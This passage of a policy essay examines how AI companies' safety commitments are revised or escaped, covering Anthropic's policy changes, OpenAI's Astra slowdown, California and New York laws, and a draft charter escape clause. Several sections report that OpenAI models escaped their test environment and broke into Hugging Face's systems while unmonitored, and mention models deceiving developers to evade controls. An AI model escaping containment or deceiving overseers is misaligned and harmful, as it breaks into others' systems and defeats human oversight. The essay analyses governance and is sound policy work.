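Anthropic (2023) based the first version of its policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) requires stricter precautions than the one below. Anthropic placed its models at the time at ASL-2 and committed to pause training, delay releases, or both, whenever it became able to build more capable models before it could follow the precautions for their level.

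In its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured the danger of its models against what people could already do without them, so a model could move to a lower level if dangerous information became easier to find elsewhere. But Anthropic did not count information available from other companies' language models, because counting it could lead to a "race to the bottom". It allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

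Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then, including five times in 2026. The table lists the main changes and the reasons Anthropic gave for them.

| Date | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; early signs that a model can replicate itself lead to more testing, not automatically to stricter safeguards; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests, and the replication threshold was set too low |
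| March 2025 | No more promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; new reports on overall risk and public safety goals | A pause by one company could make the world less safe |
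| April to July 2026 | The trust may request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers; at least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company |

Anthropic made the May 2025 revision eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. Its reasoning about insiders may have been sound, but the company narrowed the security standard just before having to meet it.

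The February 2026 revision was the most controversial. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quoted Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted a board member who wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

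Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded safety commitments from any AI company were worthless. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, recalled that employees had said they might revise the earlier policy as they learned more, but had never said it depended on other companies adopting something similar. The commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

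The research organisation GovAI also reacted rather negatively at first, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The policy became shallower because Anthropic promised less about its future models, so an outsider who looked only at its current safeguards would have noticed no difference.

### Invoking a clause or rewriting the policy

No company appears to have formally invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI would have to announce doing so, and its public account of the risks it faced in August 2026 does not mention it. Anthropic did not cite its footnote when it dropped the commitment to pause. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless ones carry on, "has not yet arisen".

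In February 2026 Anthropic could in principle have used either route. The table compares them under the policy then in force.

| | Using the footnote | Rewriting the policy |
|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | A rival has passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or is about to | Nothing |
| What Anthropic must disclose | The overall risk from AI, including its own models | The new text and a list of changes |
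| What else it must do | Lobby for regulation | Nothing |
| What it can loosen | The safeguards required at a threshold | Anything |

The footnote qualified the sentence about how Anthropic changes its policy, so using it probably required the same approval as rewriting the policy. It therefore had no advantage for a company that wanted relief. Governments chose antidumping duties over Article XIX for similar reasons. Rewriting has since become slightly easier, because Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version before it took effect and can now publish it the same day.

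No AI company appears to have accepted a penalty to suspend a promise and then resumed it, as parties under pressure do in Rosendorff and Milner's model. If a company loses little by rewriting its policy, there is no use in carefully setting the penalty for using the escape clause. Suppose a company loses 5 by using the clause and 1 by rewriting the policy. It will rewrite the policy as soon as a promise becomes more than slightly inconvenient, just as the parties in the worked example ignored a treaty with a fee of 1.

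The clauses may also have gone unused because no rival had clearly triggered them. They are only a few years old, and governments hardly used the GATT's security exception for about seventy years. Rivals' safeguards are also hard to check, because when a model stays on its developer's own computers, outsiders know mainly what the developer chooses to reveal. The clearest trigger would be a highly capable model whose developer published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because users could then remove the safeguards.

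However, the footnote did not relieve the competitive pressure that Anthropic said it was under. The company was worried about what rivals might do later, while the footnote applied only once a rival had passed a threshold or was about to. A broader trigger might have been more useful to Anthropic, but a clause that applied whenever the company expected rivals to be careless would hardly have restrained it.

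### Whether the early promises were too rigid

A more charitable explanation is that Anthropic made promises in 2023 that no company could have kept, and has been correcting them since. Anthropic (2026) said the February version resulted from more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. Rewriting a badly designed rule is the right response, because suspending the rule temporarily leaves the fault in place.

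Some of the revisions fit this explanation well. In 2023 Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it" and predicted that its ideas about the higher levels would change a lot. Some of the tests it specified soon became outdated. The revisions also tightened the policy in places as well as loosening it, adding a threshold for automated research in 2024 and giving the trustees a role in outside reviews in 2026. Anthropic would have had no reason to make these additions if it had only wanted to be free of its promises.

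The explanation fits the pause commitment less well. Anthropic had considered competition in 2023 and decided that other companies' dangerous models did not excuse its own, so the problem was not new to it in 2026. The commitment had not failed in practice either. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards in place in 2025 instead of pausing, and it dropped the commitment before any publicly known case in which the policy would have required it to pause.

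Anthropic may still have learned that a pause would have much larger downsides than it had expected. Drafters who foresee pressure to break a promise have good reason not to make it rigid. But they could include an escape clause that suspends the promise for six months once an outside reviewer confirms the need, and then restores it. Anthropic removed the promise instead, which suggests either that it expected the pressure to last or that it no longer believed in pausing unilaterally.

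OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is the closest thing to a test of whether a company can keep a rigid promise. Its framework requires it to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical capability, until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

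*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and introduced monitoring that added roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. OpenAI took these steps without any agreement from its rivals.

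Some Astra training and testing continued under stricter security, so this was not a full halt. OpenAI was still defining its new security requirements at the time and did not formally place Astra at the Critical level until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule exactly depends on when the rule began to apply and whether the new controls met the Critical standard.

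OpenAI also had reasons to slow down besides its promise. During a security test, its models had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. After such an incident, OpenAI might have stopped to fix its security even without a framework.

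OpenAI's slowdown therefore doesn't prove that the rule restrained it. But it is evidence that one company can pause on its own despite competition, at least for a few weeks. Eleven days after its first warning about Astra, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover the new safeguards. In 2025 it had expected to do so before any model reached the Critical level, but on 1 September it was still referring readers to the 2025 version. If the revision makes the new monitoring a lasting requirement, it will be an example of a company rewriting its policy to promise more.

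### Promises to slow down if others do

Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with commitments that depend on its competitors. The two main ones concern what it calls "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

The first promise applies if Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same argument about its own model. Anthropic will then match their precautions,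 and delay until it can do so.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, where Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". This may be both the most likely situation and the most dangerous. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's registration statement as claiming that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Roughly the same ability defines a highly capable model, so the promises take effect just when a delay would hurt Anthropic's business most.

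A competitor clause keeps a promise in force until the company shows that a rival is careless. Anthropic's second commitment, by contrast, has no force until the company has strong evidence that all its rivals are careful. The difference matters a lot when evidence is scarce. Suppose a company has four rivals, each with an 80% chance of being careful, and it can get strong evidence about any one of them half the time. It then has a 10% chance of showing that a given rival is careless, so a promise with a competitor clause stays in force with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%. It has a 40% chance of showing that a given rival is careful, so a commitment like Anthropic's takes effect with probability 0.4⁴, or less than 3%, even though all four rivals are careful 41% of the time.

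A company's promise to pause only if its rivals do gives them a reason to join in, as long as they believe it. If the company will pause unconditionally, its rivals can carry on and gain ground. According to Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in an essay in mid-2026 that it expected to join a slowdown or a temporary pause if its leading rivals took part and it could verify that they had. Anthropic was predicting what it would do, which is weaker than committing to do it.

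Anthropic's own requirements for a credible slowdown would be hard to meet. Several well-funded laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead.

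Support for a joint slowdown grew over the summer. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman also said developers might have to pace their progress to give society time to adapt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for joint action by the laboratories and for government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another.

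None of this commits any company to slow down on a particular date. If three companies each promise to slow down once the other two have done so, all three can keep their promises without ever slowing down. States avoid this problem with treaties that take effect once enough members have joined. A similar agreement between AI companies might conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about this law already discourages AI companies from working together on safety, and that policymakers could give them clearer protection.

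## Whether outsiders can put a price on leaving the mission

A company that can rewrite its promise without penalty has no reason to accept a penalty for suspending it. To change that, someone outside the company would need the power to penalize or block the rewrite. Several American states now have laws regulating safety frameworks, two attorneys general have obtained commitments from OpenAI, and a few companies have given a foundation or trust a veto over their purpose.

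### Laws that make a safety framework binding

California's SB 53 applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Each company chooses its own safeguards but can be fined for breaking its framework.

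The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendment replaced much of the original text with language from California's law. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still differs from California's law in a few ways.

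| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for justifying a material change | 30 days | 30 days |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | The attorney general | The attorney general |
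| Who receives the reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office that the developers pay for |

New York originally planned fines ten times as large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has since passed its own law on safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

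A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that SB 53 covers. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million to a company, fines deter it only if the state can prove at least 50 violations, and the law doesn't specify how to count them.

Larger fines would not solve the problem, because SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework, not for changing it. Suppose a framework requires an outside test before every release. A company that releases a model without the test has broken the law, but if it deletes the requirement the day before, it can release the same model legally and owes the public only an explanation within 30 days.

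The law also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the state can enforce. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two months later, it dropped its commitment to pause. The law's duty to justify changes may not have applied, but Anthropic explained the change anyway.

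### How the duty to justify compares with a treaty's

Under the WTO's safeguards agreement, a government must publish its evidence before it acts, and a panel can reject its case. SB 53 lets a company act before publishing its justification and sets no standard for its reasons, so the company could apparently just say that its rivals were moving faster. The attorney general can sue if the company never publishes a justification or makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but nothing in the text lets anyone overrule a reason that is honest but weak.

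The duty is closer to the notice a state files when it derogates from a human-rights treaty, except that the company doesn't have to say when the change will end. Those notices seemed to restrain governments most where courts and voters could use them. In a company, employees are the most likely to use such a notice. SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel.

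Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while the government checks their claims. They consider it a critical first step but think California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. One of the writers is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former trustee who now works for Anthropic.

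OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face shows how narrow the reporting duty is. Most of the incidents that SB 53 requires a company to report involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Without those, an escape counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. A company could lose control of hundreds of agents for days and still argue that it had nothing to report. Neither state requires an outside audit, so nobody independent has to confirm a company's claims about its own compliance.

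Congress could also override both laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the federal attempts of the past year were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. In November one of its two sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Even without a statute, federal pressure may have had some effect. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI.

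### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

State officials had more bargaining power over OpenAI's 2025 restructuring than a disclosure law gives them, because they could have sued to stop it. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The attorney general therefore partly fills the role of the counterparty that a corporate mission otherwise lacks.

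Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for commitments. The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI requires the foundation to give 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission, a change of control, or a reduction in the foundation's own rights. The notice doesn't count as filed until it contains all the material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal at the foundation's expense.

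Other terms concern safety. A committee of the foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it, and the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission. That is much stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who can weigh the mission against profit.

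A court in San Francisco settles disputes over the memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI therefore can't rewrite it on its own, the way it can rewrite its safety framework.

Under the memorandum, OpenAI must notify California of a change in its mission, but the state has no right to refuse one. An attorney general who objected would have to find grounds in charity law and persuade a judge. If the change went through, OpenAI would pay nothing beyond the cost of the review, and the old mission would not return. Members of the public can't enforce the terms, because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties. California also has interests of its own. The memorandum commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state and mentions the jobs and tax revenue the company brings.

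*OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reported that critics considered the agreement full of holes. A year later, the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing one.

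The attorneys general have nonetheless been willing to act against OpenAI. California opened an investigation in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack and then served a subpoena, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

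California has also sued the foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and that it ignored or missed signs of their escape in the weeks before the attack. The title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to businesses generally, so California could bring a similar case against a company that had given it no undertakings. The undertakings give the state earlier warning and regular access to the company, whose senior people must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

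### A veto that somebody else holds

The California memorandum also describes a private veto. OpenAI's company can't amend the part of its charter that states its mission unless the foundation approves in writing. Anthropic's trust has no such veto because it can protect the company's purpose only through the directors it elects.

OpenAI's veto lasts as long as the foundation keeps its special Class N shares, and the foundation's board can give them up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control, which requires notice to California. The greater weakness is that nine of the 11 people who would consider a request from the company to give up the shares also run the company.

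The news agency Reuters has had a more independent arrangement for over forty years. In 1941 its newspaper owners adopted principles that committed it to unbiased reporting and barred any single interest, group or faction from controlling it. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, a separate company run by trustees received a single Founders Share, which carried enough votes to defeat any change to the rules protecting the principles. Those rules also limited any one shareholder to less than 15% of the company.

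In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company would own about 53% of the merged business, which the principles forbade. The trustees agreed to the sale. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive on its own. In return, the merged group adopted the principles and the trustees received a similar share in it.

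The principles are still in force, and Reuters has kept its reputation for independence through several changes of management. The share may have helped, though journalists and customers who valued unbiased news would have resisted interference anyway. But the exception for the Thomson family turned out to be permanent. The family's stake had grown to roughly 70% by 2025, long after the financial weakness that justified the exception had passed.

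The trustees could hardly have consented to a merger for only two years, because merged companies are hard to separate. But a company can often restore a safeguard it has suspended, so a veto holder could reasonably agree to a suspension with an end date.

### A model escape clause

The draft below combines a veto holder like the Reuters trustees with the time limits of the WTO's safeguards agreement and the notice that OpenAI must give California. It belongs in the charter because a company can too easily rewrite its safety framework.

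1. The company may suspend a safeguard listed in this charter if an outside event that it did not cause has made the safeguard largely useless, or threatens to leave the company unable to pay its debts within six months. It may not suspend its purpose, or any safeguard whose loss it could not later undo.
2. Three reviewers, whom the veto holder appoints and the company pays, must first confirm the event. They must also find that the suspension would not significantly increase the risk of mass harm, even if every company in the same position did likewise. If they have not agreed within 21 days, the safeguard stays.
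3. For each month of suspension, the company pays a fixed fee into a fund that protects the public against the risk concerned. The fee comes from a deposit that the company made when it adopted this clause. Its executives receive no bonuses and sell no shares until the suspension ends.
4. A suspension lasts 90 days. The reviewers may extend it once, for another 90. The company may not suspend the same safeguard again for a year.
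5. The safeguard then applies again without a vote, and the company withdraws any product that does not meet it.
6. Nobody may amend this clause or the listed safeguards without the veto holder's consent and 21 days' notice to the attorney general.

The last term matters most, because without it the company would amend the charter instead of paying. The ban on bonuses addresses Buzard's point that a penalty has little effect if the people who want the escape don't bear it.

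The fee has to deter the company from inventing emergencies that might fool the reviewers. Suppose dropping a safeguard is worth $20 million a month to the company in ordinary times and $120 million a month when it is under pressure. A fee of $30 million a month makes a false claim unprofitable. In a real emergency, a three-month suspension costs $90 million and brings in $360 million, so the company still has good reason to use the clause. The deposit would have to be $180 million to cover the longest possible suspension. These figures are invented, and drafters would have to guess the real ones years in advance.

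### If a rival releases an unsafe model

Suppose an AI company's rival publishes the weights of a model that gives detailed help with making biological weapons. The company's model has a filter that blocks such questions, but it also blocks many legitimate biologists, who start moving to the rival. The company asks to suspend the filter.

The reviewers can test the rival's model because its weights are public. If it is as capable as the company's, the filter may no longer prevent much harm, and they could allow the suspension. If the company's model is better at this work, they should refuse. Under a competitor clause, the company would make this judgement alone and could treat its own contribution to the danger as negligible, whereas the reviewers have to consider what would happen if every developer dropped its filter.

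The clause works less well once the suspension ends. After 180 days the filter returns, but the rival's weights are still on the internet and the biologists still have an alternative. A temporary suspension can't deal with a permanent change, so the company would ask the veto holder for an amendment. By then the veto holder would at least have an independent finding and six months of evidence.

If the rival keeps its model on its own computers, the reviewers have no right to inspect it, so they will often lack the evidence to confirm the event. The company will then get no relief, even if its suspicions are correct.

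The clause also excludes the kind of promise that Anthropic actually gave up. A company that suspends a commitment to pause may train a more dangerous model in the meantime, and it will still know how to build that model after it restores the commitment. Drafters could include such a promise only by accepting that a single suspension might do all the damage the promise was meant to prevent.

### If the money runs out

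Suppose that the share prices of AI companies halve and the company has five months of cash left. An investor offers $10 billion if the company will release its next model without the outside tests its charter requires.

The reviewers would first have to decide whether the company caused its own trouble. It didn't cause the fall in share prices, but it may have signed enormous contracts for computing power that left it with no financial slack. Even if they accepted the emergency as real, they would probably refuse to suspend the tests, since releasing an untested model could significantly increase the risk of mass harm. They might agree to suspend something expensive but less urgent, such as a promise to spend a fixed share of the company's computing power on long-term safety research.

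That would save some money, but it would not satisfy an investor putting in $10 billion, who wants years of freedom from the tests rather than 90 days. The investor can also prolong the emergency by withholding the money until the company removes the safeguard. The fee has little influence here because the company would lose far more by failing than by paying $30 million a month.

The pressure would then fall on the veto holder, who can consent to a permanent amendment. The veto holder would hear the argument that the Reuters trustees accepted, that a mission is worth nothing if the company pursuing it doesn't survive. Consenting would remove the safeguard for good, but if the veto holder refused, the company might go bankrupt and its models might be sold to a buyer with no public mission and no such clause in its charter. SB 53 might not cover the buyer either, because it applies to companies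 that have trained a frontier model, and the buyer might not have trained one.
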